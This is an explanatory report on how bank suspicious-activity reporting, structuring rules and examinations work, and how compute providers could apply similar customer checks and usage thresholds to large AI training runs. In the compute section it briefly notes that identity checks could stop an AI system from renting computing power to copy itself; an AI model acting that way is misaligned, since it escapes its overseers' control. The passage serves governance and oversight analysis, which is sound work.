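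Many banks were unsure how much they could tell customers about a blocked payment or a closed account. On September 2, 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators addressed this in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. A bank may discuss the underlying transactions, ask about the source of funds, and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. The agencies accept that a customer might then guess that a SAR exists, but the bank can't confirm it.

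The law also protects banks and their employees from liability for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. Without this protection, a bank might not report its suspicions for fear of a lawsuit. With it, a bank loses little more than staff time by filing a mistaken report, but can be penalized for failing to file a required one.

### Cash reports and structuring

Banks must also file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The bank adds up a customer's cash transactions over a business day, including those at different branches or in different accounts, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Two cash deposits of $9,500 on the same business day would therefore trigger this report, but the same deposits made on consecutive business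 days would not.

The duty to report large cash transactions falls on the bank, so a customer who split up transactions to stay below the reporting threshold could argue that nobody had broken the law. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself in 1986, and prosecutors can now charge customers with it without proving where the money came from.

The ban on structuring therefore also covers people whose money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed $160,000 to a casino in Reno and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors must still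 prove that the customer was trying to avoid a report.

A bank usually cannot see whether a customer intends to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 every few days because that is what she earns commits no crime. One who holds back part of her takings to avoid the report does, but their account statements may look the same. For years many banks filed SARs on such patterns as a precaution. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings*. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. Northfield's unexplained cash and quick wire abroad would probably be enough.

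### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. If 100 of a bank's 1,000,000 accounts belong to launderers, software that flags 90 percent of those accounts and 1 percent of the rest will produce 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert at random then has less than a 1 percent chance of finding a launderer.

The bank could make the software stricter or have people check its alerts. The table shows the results if stricter software caught 70 percent of launderers and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other customers. In the last row, analysts review the original software's alerts and pass on 90 percent of the flagged launderers and 5 percent of the flagged innocent customers.

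| Method | Launderers flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Launderers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter software | 70 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Original software, then analysts | 81 | about 500 | 14% |

Human review helps a lot in this example, but six out of seven cases that reach the investigators still involve innocent people, and 19 launderers have escaped detection.

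Real banks also discard most of their alerts. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. The other 24 weren't necessarily all false, since several alerts about the same customer can lead to a single report. A SAR records only a suspicion, so the survey doesn't show how many launderers the banks found.

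Banks have trouble improving their software because they rarely learn which reports were right. They also have no record of the launderers they missed. A real bank could only guess at its software's success rate, which the invented example sets at 90 percent.

### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that high penalties for failing to report can make reports less useful. A bank can never be certain that a transaction is innocent. If the government punishes the bank whenever an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering, the bank will file reports to protect itself, a practice the industry calls defensive filing.

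In a simplified version of the argument, let *p* be the probability that a transaction is laundering and that the government later finds out, *F* the penalty for not having reported it, and *c* the cost of a report. The bank's expected loss from not reporting is *p* × *F*, so it reports when *p* × *F* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*F*. If a report costs $500 and the penalty is $50,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1 percent chance of leading to the penalty. If the penalty is $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

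At that point the bank may be reporting a large share of ordinary business, and a report no longer helps the government decide where to look. If the bank reports everything, its reports are as uninformative as no reports. It also has no reason to examine transactions carefully if it is going to report them anyway. But with no penalty, it would have no reason to monitor, so the best penalty is above zero but low enough to avoid excessive reporting. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example with the $5 million penalty, a fee of $4,500 would raise the bank's cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. A compute rule that punished missed reports heavily, but not useless ones, would create the same incentive to report too much.

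Filing volumes fit the theory but do not confirm it. Takáts considered the American evidence consistent with his model because reports multiplied after the PATRIOT Act of 2001 increased penalties. FinCEN's count has since risen from 4.3 million SARs in 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. Growing fraud could also explain this rise. FinCEN's director called fraud one of the largest sources of criminal proceeds in the country in her testimony to Congress, *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki* (2026).

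In October 2024, FinCEN penalized TD Bank, and that penalty made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion in civil penalties FinCEN imposed that fiscal year. If fear drove filings, other banks should have filed more reports afterward. FinCEN's fiscal-year figures show a rise of about 2 percent, while Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 8 percent for calendar year 2025, to 4.1 million. The two series evidently count reports differently, because the gap is too large for a three-month shift in dates to explain. Neither shows anything like the fourfold jump in cash reports after the Boston conviction in 1985. Banks may have been filing defensively for so long by 2024 that one more penalty, even a huge one, changed little.

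The number of reports alone is not enough to test Takáts's theory. Part of the increase after 1985 was an improvement, because banks were filing cash reports that the law had required all along. A proper test would measure whether the average report became less useful as penalties rose.

### How many reports lead anywhere

Nobody outside the government knows what share of SARs anyone reads. Agencies searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, but 61.4 million of those searches came from federal agencies that have the data integrated into their own systems, and many of these were probably automatic. A search also covers all kinds of BSA reports, not just SARs, and may find nothing.

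The Bank Policy Institute's survey is the best-known evidence that most reports go unused. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The survey covers only large banks, and the institute's members would benefit from lighter reporting duties. The figure also leaves out reports that investigators read without needing to contact the bank, so it is closer to a minimum for the share of useful reports than an estimate of it. In a June letter to Gacki, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the survey and argued that banks should not have to report classes of transactions that rarely lead to law enforcement action.

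Agencies' own figures look much better, partly because they are percentages of investigations instead of reports. IRS criminal investigators searched BSA data in 94 percent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year. In 88.6 percent of the investigations they opened, the main subject appeared in at least one BSA report. But any business owner who handles cash is likely to appear in a cash report, so a match doesn't prove that the report helped. Only 11.7 percent of the new investigations began with a BSA report. About nine in ten of those reports were SARs, so SARs started roughly one in ten new investigations.

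The share of active FBI investigations linked to suspicious activity reports (SARs) or cash reports ranges from 15 percent for international terrorism to 48 percent for organized drug crime. Across five programs, the FBI connected about 20,000 SARs to people under investigation in the 2025 fiscal year. That is only 0.4 percent of one year's SARs, although many other agencies use them too.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 72 percent of the relevant staff at six federal agencies had used BSA reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In FinCEN's latest survey of about 1,400 users, 90 percent found that BSA data helped identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the survey's response rate was low and that it did not check whether those who replied were typical.

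Law enforcement's main reply to the critics is that a report can become useful years later. If nobody investigates Northfield now but the police arrest the owner of the foreign trading company in 2029, they could search his company's name and find the $37,000 wire. Reports can also be useful in bulk. FinCEN analyzed 67,540 reports of suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025 to find trends that no single report would show.

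This reply weakens the crying-wolf argument, because extra reports do less harm in a database that investigators search by name than in a pile that somebody must read. Defensive filing mainly makes reports less useful as a source of new leads, and judging by the IRS figures, investigators more often use them to look up existing suspects. But the same reply could justify collecting reports on every transaction in the country. A better argument would include data on how often investigators open reports of different ages, so that the government could drop the kinds that almost nobody uses.

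Keeping millions of reports is also risky, since many describe innocent people. In November 2026, FinCEN disclosed "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems", according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. The agency had not said whether the intruder saw any SARs. FinCEN has also had less money to protect and analyze its data. According to Legis1, it was cut by $17.9 million and 30 full-time positions for the 2026 fiscal year.

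### Sharing what each bank can see

When a launderer uses five banks, each bank sees only part of the scheme. Two sections of the PATRIOT Act let investigators and banks combine their information.

Section 314(a) lets law enforcement agencies, through FinCEN, ask thousands of financial institutions whether they have accounts or transactions for a named suspect. The agency must have credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism. Institutions normally search their records and respond within two weeks. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject. Because investigators start with a suspect, the system largely avoids false alarms, but it can't find people investigators don't already suspect.

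Section 314(b) lets registered institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits when they do. Northfield's bank could ask the bank that holds the friend's account whether he had withdrawn $38,000 in cash. If he hadn't, the loan story would be less believable. The banks could discuss the transactions and prepare a joint SAR, but outside the joint filing neither could reveal that it had filed one.

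Participation is voluntary, and banks use the section for only a small share of their reports. The number of registered institutions rose from about 6,100 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, to about 7,200 a year later. SARs that mentioned such sharing rose from 48,223 to about 65,480, or 1.4 percent of the total. The number of institutions that mentioned it stayed near 1,690, so most of the growth came from heavier use.

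Banks were cautious partly because they were unsure whether the legal protection covered fraud. FinCEN said in June 2026 that it does, that banks can share information in real time, and that there are no set limits on the types of data, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. Real-time sharing could help a bank stop a payment while the money is still there, which a SAR filed a month later cannot do. But American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that the guidance is FinCEN's reading of the law and that no court has tested it. A legal challenge might come from a customer who lost several accounts because of one bank's mistaken suspicion.

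### Lighter duties since 2025

The October 2025 guidance on structuring also reduced paperwork. Many banks had been reviewing reported customers every ninety days to see whether the activity continued, and writing a memo whenever they decided not to file. Regulators said neither is mandatory, according to RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). A bank can rely on its normal monitoring instead of the ninety-day reviews. Skipping the memos saves time, but an examiner who later disagrees with a decision will have less evidence of why the bank made it.

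In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to banks' anti-money-laundering programs that could reduce defensive filing more directly. It acknowledged that a bank cannot detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper program, regulators would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In Takáts's model, this would lower the expected penalty for a single missed transaction and let banks report fewer weak suspicions. But banks will keep filing defensively if they expect examiners to criticize every missing report.

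The proposal does not change the reporting rules, including the dollar thresholds. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of both parties pressed Gacki at a July hearing to raise the $10,000 cash threshold. If the threshold had kept pace with consumer prices since 1970, it would now be above $80,000. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

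GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) concluded that changes could reduce the burden on filers while still giving law enforcement useful information. A higher threshold would eliminate many reports on ordinary businesses, but it would also make structuring more efficient. A runner who took $9,000 to each of twenty branches, as launderers' runners did in the 1980s, could place $180,000 a day. If the threshold were $30,000, he could place $580,000 with deposits of $29,000. Relying on long relationships has a similar weakness. Most customers of twenty years are probably honest, but launderers would have a reason to pay more to use an old account.

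## What compute providers could monitor and report

Just as a bank compares payments with what it knows about a customer's business, a compute provider could compare the chips a customer uses with the work the customer said it would do. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a scheme based on this comparison. No government has adopted the whole scheme, although the 2024 US proposal had several of the same parts.

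### From order to report

The scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

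Suppose a company called Calder Weather orders enough chips to cross the threshold and says it will train a forecasting model. The provider would ask for Calder's founding documents, its tax number, and a list of its directors, board members and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would collect names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers. It would check all this against domestic and foreign government registers. Banks ask most companies for much less, but a provider would have few customers of this size.

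Calder would also describe its project in general terms. If Calder planned to rent some of the chips to others, the provider would look into those renters too. During the contract, the provider would watch for changes, such as an order much larger than the project seemed to need or a pattern of use that didn't fit the stated purpose.

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and the provider would report customers that matched one. The suggested warning signs include the following:

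- the customer is on a US sanctions or export-control list
- its owners, board or senior managers have strong ties to a country of concern
- its users log in from such a country, or exchange large amounts of data with it
- the source of its money is unclear
- it asks for far more computing power than leading models normally need

These signs are not equally useful. A match with a sanctions list is a clear reason to act, while a director's post at a foreign research institute may be innocent. The last of these signs would regularly flag the best-known AI companies, because each generation of leading models has tended to need more computing power than the one before. The government would learn from those reports who is training such models, but the reports wouldn't be evidence of wrongdoing.

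A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with help from FinCEN, BIS and others. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. The provider would keep records of the customers it refused as well as those it accepted. Egan and Heim add that checking that a customer is a genuine legal entity could also stop an AI system from renting computing power to copy itself.

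### Four roles for a provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, went beyond customer checks and described four roles that a provider could play:

- As a securer, it protects its data centers and its customers' models from theft.
- As a record keeper, it stores information about who used its chips and how much, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident.
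- As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their use matches what they declared.
- As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

Providers already keep detailed records and can close any account. The paper also describes identity checks as feasible for the largest customers. It expresses less confidence in security, because the usual protections work against ordinary criminals but probably not against expert hackers backed by a state. Weak security also limits these other measures, because a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to rent chips to train it, so no check on the provider's training customers would find him.

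The paper separates keeping records from reporting them. In many cases the provider would tell the government about a customer only when it found a violation or received a legal demand, much as a bank files a suspicious activity report. For very large training runs, regulators might want a report every time, as they do for large cash deposits. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could also notify the government directly and show the provider proof before training starts. The government could then compare the developer's figures with the provider's, which is how the Treasury first suspected the Massachusetts banks in the 1980s. The comparison would be less useful where the provider has invested in the developer, since both would gain from a false report.

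### What the bill reveals

Providers collect a lot of technical information to bill customers and keep the machines running. The table is based on Heim and colleagues' survey of this data.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can reveal | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
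| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the chips are working together, and how hard | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity inside each chip | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the computation, and clues to its type | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the customer is making | Not applicable |

Networking is especially useful for telling whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Chips that train one large model constantly exchange results, so the developer needs thousands of them in one place with very fast connections. The chips exchange little data with the internet during training. A company that answers users' questions with a finished model can divide the work among smaller groups of chips, which send and receive messages over the internet all day.

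The provider can't tell from any of this what a model is for. Calder's weather model and a model that designs proteins could produce identical invoices. President Biden's AI order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Thirty-two modern chips can perform that many in about ninety days. A large provider may have thousands of customers renting that many chips, and it couldn't use their bills to identify the ones training biological models.

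The provider could ask, but the answer would be hard to check. Some newer chips can run a customer's work in a sealed area that even the provider cannot read. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact, such as that it didn't use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

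### Seventy million chip-hours

Biden's main threshold for reporting a training run was 10²⁶ operations. Suppose each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, about 40 percent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. The run then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours. That is roughly 32,000 chips running for ninety days.

How many chip-hours a run takes depends heavily on how efficiently the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size takes around 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34 percent of top speed, or about 130 million chip-hours. This estimate seems too high, because at 34 percent of the H100's usual rating of 990 trillion operations per second, about 38,000 chips would be enough to finish in the same time.

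A provider also cannot assume that a customer used all its chip-hours for one model. According to Egan and Heim, developers may use two to four times as much computing power in total as in the final training run, because they experiment first. A customer billed for 70 million chip-hours might have used only 17 to 35 million of them for the finished model. Chip-hours therefore give an upper limit on the size of a model.

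Egan and Heim proposed warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which here would be about 35 and 56 million chip-hours. A customer with 32,000 chips would cross the threshold eighteen days after the second warning, which leaves some time for an identity check. A customer with 200,000 chips would cross it in less than three days. The provider should therefore do most of its checking when it negotiates the contract.

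If a customer spread the same run evenly over three providers, each would count about 23 million chip-hours, a third of the threshold and too little even for the first warning. All three could follow the scheme correctly without knowing that the customer had crossed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of providers' data, along with the lack of any data on companies that own their chips.

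Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers to stay below the reporting threshold would be difficult in practice. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the current one. If the threshold is just above current models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few providers are large enough. This argument works well for a run of 10²⁷ operations but not for one of 10²⁶, which a developer could split among only two or three providers.

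Even if a customer split the work among three providers, each would still see that customer using nearly 11,000 chips for three months. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total. A provider that questioned everyone using more than 10,000 chips would question this customer.

### Two true alerts and two false ones

Almost all the invented bank's alerts were false because launderers were so rare among its million customers. Suppose a compute provider has an equally accurate test, which flags 90 percent of bad customers and 1 percent of good ones, but only 200 large customers, two of them bad. On average, the test would flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bad customers and 198 × 0.01 = 1.98 good ones, so almost half the alerts would be correct.

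The improvement in accuracy comes from assuming that 1 percent of the large customers are bad, compared with 0.01 percent at the bank. Nobody knows the real share. If it were as low as the bank's, the provider would usually have no bad customers and would still get two false alerts. But two false alerts are easy to deal with, whatever the share of bad customers. The provider could even do without the test, since eight analysts could review all 200 customers every year if a full review took one analyst two weeks.

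The small number of large customers is the best reason to think monitoring could work better for compute than for banks. It means analysts can use their judgment in every case, which is impractical for any bank. They would still have to know what to look for, and they would see only their own company's customers.

### No counterpart to FinCEN

A bank that files a suspicious activity report suspects a crime defined by law. Training a large model is not a crime, so if Calder's project made its provider uneasy, the provider would have to decide for itself what it suspected. Reports from different providers might then have little in common, and some would reflect only an analyst's dislike of a customer's nationality or research field.

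Export control is the main exception, because the November 2026 rule, with its limit of 12,000,000 TPP, gives sellers and data centers a specific violation to look for.

A provider would also need somewhere to send its reports. In 2023, Egan and Heim observed that no established body policed access to cloud computing. Data centers must now tell BIS when they use the exception for recommender systems, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney note, but BIS can't use these reports to total what each customer rents from every provider. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates much stricter controls, would have providers report suspicious activity to "oversight bodies" that governments would first have to set up.

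A central office could solve the three-provider problem with fairly little information. Suppose every provider had to report any customer that used more than a tenth of the threshold, or about 7 million chip-hours. The office would receive three reports of 23 million chip-hours and add them up. To avoid these reports, a customer would need at least ten providers. The office would also need ownership records to recognize that the three accounts belonged to the same customer.

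Without a central office, providers could share information directly with each other, as banks may under section 314(b), but no equivalent law protects them from lawsuits for doing so. US antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim point to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim recommend similar guidance for compute, or protection written into law.

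Sharing customer data raises a more serious antitrust problem for compute providers than for banks. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out chips, so a shared list of large customers could reveal when a rival was training its next model. Two providers could instead use private set intersection, which shows them only the customers they have in common. But it needs the names to match, so it could miss a customer that uses a different subsidiary at each provider. A central office would avoid much of the antitrust problem because the providers would never see each other's data.

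### Telling training from other work

Providers would have fewer customers to question if they could tell which ones were training models. In 2024, the best evidence that this was possible came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs at MIT. Programs trained on this data could classify AI jobs by model type with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to commercial data centers, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

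More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. To distinguish training from other work, they used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Taking these readings once a second doesn't slow the chips down or reveal the customer's code or data. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate over 1,404 runs on nine chip models.

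The classifier labeled 3.06 percent of non-training work as training, so a provider that tested 10,000 such jobs would expect about 306 wrong labels. The share of honest customers flagged would be a different figure, because nearly all training is honest too. Testing every job would give providers the same problem with false alarms that banks have, so a provider should first identify its largest customers and then classify only their work.

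The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, while a run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of thousands. A classifier could do worse at that scale because other jobs share the building, or better because a huge training run is so distinctive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the total electricity load of a data center with one dominant training run and many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and compares it with the load when inference replaces the dominant run. The smaller jobs' power use can have a similar rhythm to the large run's, which makes the large run harder to pick out.

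Power measurements may be more useful to inspectors than to providers, who can already read the chips' own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe. Five seconds of data were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. An inspector could use this method where a company runs its own data center and might alter the sensor readings. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Monthly totals would help officials estimate how many chips were running, but they wouldn't show the second-by-second pattern needed to identify the type of work.

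*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the use of more precise numbers an unreliable way to tell training from inference, because some developers train large models at low precision. Reinforcement learning is also making the boundary less clear. The model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, so much of a training run can consist of the same work as inference. A classifier's accuracy on such runs would have to be tested separately.

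### Whether a training threshold still finds the right customers

A training threshold finds the right customers if the models that take the most computing power to train are also the most dangerous. That was a reasonable approximation in 2023, although Egan and Heim already knew of small models that raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They thought a threshold low enough to catch those models would cover far too many customers.

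More efficient training weakens the approximation. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth as many in three years, or under 9 million chip-hours. Developers have already trained capable models with far fewer operations than the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites reported totals of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. At the speed assumed above, DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 2.3 million chip-hours, or 3 percent of the threshold.

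Companies have also been spending more on training, so a fixed threshold would cover a growing number of ordinary businesses and still miss some of the models it was meant to catch. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews for this reason, but changing the threshold wouldn't make training compute a better measure of danger.

Inference causes a different problem, because a developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try many times and choosing the best result. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though many of these techniques stop helping after a certain point. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does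 more work on each answer. None of the threshold rules that paper surveys imposes duties based on inference.

Heavy inference also needs a lot of chips, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that this could give know-your-customer rules another point of control. A company that ran a model on 20,000 rented chips for a year would use 175 million chip-hours, which a provider would notice. The same paper proposes estimating a system's abilities from a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. A provider usually couldn't calculate this, because the customer may have trained the model somewhere else.

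*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible fix, in which the rules would cover models above 10²⁶ operations, and also models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from extra inference. Developers could apply this criterion to their own models, but providers would struggle to, because they can't see what kind of training a model has had, and a customer can reach 10²⁴ operations with about 320 chips in ninety days. If 5,000 customers rented that much and ten of them were bad, the test from the earlier example would produce nine true alerts and about fifty false ones.

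Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggest that developers could use distributed training to exceed some proposed thresholds without one large data center, though at extra cost.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations still identifies companies that rent enough chips for the largest training runs. It is much less reliable for finding dangerous models. It is also far higher than the limit BIS chose for export controls.

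Providers could serve all these aims better by counting every chip a customer rents, whatever the purpose, and asking more questions as the total grows. They could start without a classifier, and a company that only ran a popular chatbot could quickly explain its high usage. But a larger number of ordinary businesses would have to answer questions, and if the lowest threshold covered many thousands of customers, most of the alerts would again be false.

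## How bank examiners work, and what a compute regulator could borrow

Bank examiners regularly inspect every US bank's defenses against money laundering, even when nobody suspects the bank of breaking the law. The law requires an inspection in each examination cycle, according to FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*, a chapter of the manual that the federal bank regulators share. A cycle usually lasts 12 to 18 months. No official inspects compute providers in this way.

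### The program a bank must have

Examiners mainly judge the bank's compliance program, not its individual customers. In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for such programs, and in 2001 it made them mandatory, as FinCEN (2026) recounts in a proposal to revise them. A bank's program must include:

- internal controls, the procedures that employees follow to comply with the rules
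- independent testing of those procedures
- an officer responsible for daily compliance
- training for the employees who need it
- customer due diligence, including the monitoring of accounts

The program must be in writing, and the bank's board must approve it. Examiners review the written program and also check whether employees follow it. The 2020 edition of the manual, which the Florida Office of Financial Regulation has adopted into its rules, gives examples of good controls. For instance, the employee who fills in a suspicious activity report generally shouldn't also decide whether to file it.

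Independent testing is an audit of the program. An outside firm can do it, or bank employees who have no part in the work they test. The testers report directly to the board, so the compliance officer can't hide bad results from it. No rule sets how often a bank must test, but the manual gives every 12 to 18 months as an example.

### From request letter to findings

Before examiners visit a bank such as Northfield Software's, they send a letter asking for documents, including the bank's own assessment of which products, customers and places expose it to money laundering. If the assessment is missing or inadequate, the examiners must write one themselves. They also read the latest independent test and its working papers. If that test was good, they can do less testing of their own.

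Before the visit, examiners can download the bank's suspicious activity and cash reports from FinCEN's database and look for customers who appear often. They don't hold banks to a quota of reports, and the FFIEC instructs them not to criticize a bank solely because it files fewer than similar banks. They should still ask why a bank's filings have suddenly risen or fallen.

The examiners then test samples. They might open 60 company files to check that each contains the required identification and names the beneficial owners, read the reasons analysts gave for closing alerts, and compare a list of large cash transactions with the reports the bank filed. If 5 percent of the company files have a serious fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance is 45 percent. Sampling therefore finds the common faults that examiners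 need to know about to judge a program, but it is likely to miss a single launderer.

A violation matters more if it is systemic. One late cash report is usually an isolated violation. A programming error that stops the bank from reporting any cash deposited at machines is systemic, even if few customers use the machines. According to FFIEC's *Developing Conclusions and Finalizing the Exam*, examiners discuss their conclusions with managers and put the important ones in a written report, and the board must hear about every systemic violation.

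The bank can often correct faults without a formal order. If that isn't enough, its regulator can take informal action, such as a written agreement that normally stays private, or formal action, such as a public order or a penalty. The examination report is confidential.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had a compliance officer, monitoring software, a training program and internal auditors. Yet from January 2018 to April 2024 it left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy charges. The fullest account is in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), although the bank neither admitted nor denied the order's findings beyond those in its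 plea agreements.

TD Bank screened only about 2 percent of its domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries wages and bill payments, and almost no checks. Employees had proposed a monitoring rule for these transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. The bank added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 to late 2022, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. (FinCEN's dates differ slightly, with a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015.)

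TD Bank's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a monitoring rule can exist and do almost nothing. From 2020 the bank monitored Zelle payments with rules meant for much larger wire transfers. One rule produced an alert only if a personal account received at least two transfers totaling $10,000 or more within five business days. Zelle's limits were $2,500 a day and $10,000 in thirty days, so a customer sending money to an accomplice could trigger the alert only by sending the full thirty-day limit within five business days. The bank repeatedly told at least one regulator that these rules covered Zelle, without describing the thresholds.

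Managers were trying to keep costs flat while the bank grew. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were overdue for review. Between 2018 and 2021, customers the bank was already dropping received more than $5 billion in their accounts. A money launderer named Da Ying Sze and his associates moved more than $400 million through the bank. Branch employees, some of whom had accepted gift cards from him, left his name off more than 100 cash reports. Others had reported his associates internally, but a manager told them to stop sending reports for six months because an investigation was already under way.

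Regulators had some warning. In 2013 FinCEN fined TD Bank for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Ponzi scheme, and the OCC, the bank's main regulator, took parallel action. Prosecutors said that over the following decade, regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. But regulators seem to have learned very late how large the gap in monitoring was, partly because the bank did not tell them. In 2019 a committee of executives heard that 1.6 million customers had never received a risk score. It recommended against going back to fix this and discussed how to align the bank's message to regulators.

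In the summer of 2023, a consultant warned that TD Bank's new software would produce far more alerts because it covered transactions the old software missed. Executives saw at least four presentations on the difference by February 2024 but did not notify regulators. The bank began to reduce the risk only after one of its regulators found out.

An examiner who sampled TD Bank's alerts could easily have missed the gap, because a transaction that never reaches the software can't produce an alert. To find it, he would have had to start from the payment records and check whether the software had received each transaction. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) recommends this kind of tracing. Tracing ten randomly chosen domestic transfers would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

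The ABA Banking Journal lists the penalties:

| Agency | Amount |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.43 billion criminal penalty and $452.4 million forfeiture |
| FinCEN | $1.3 billion |
| OCC | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million |

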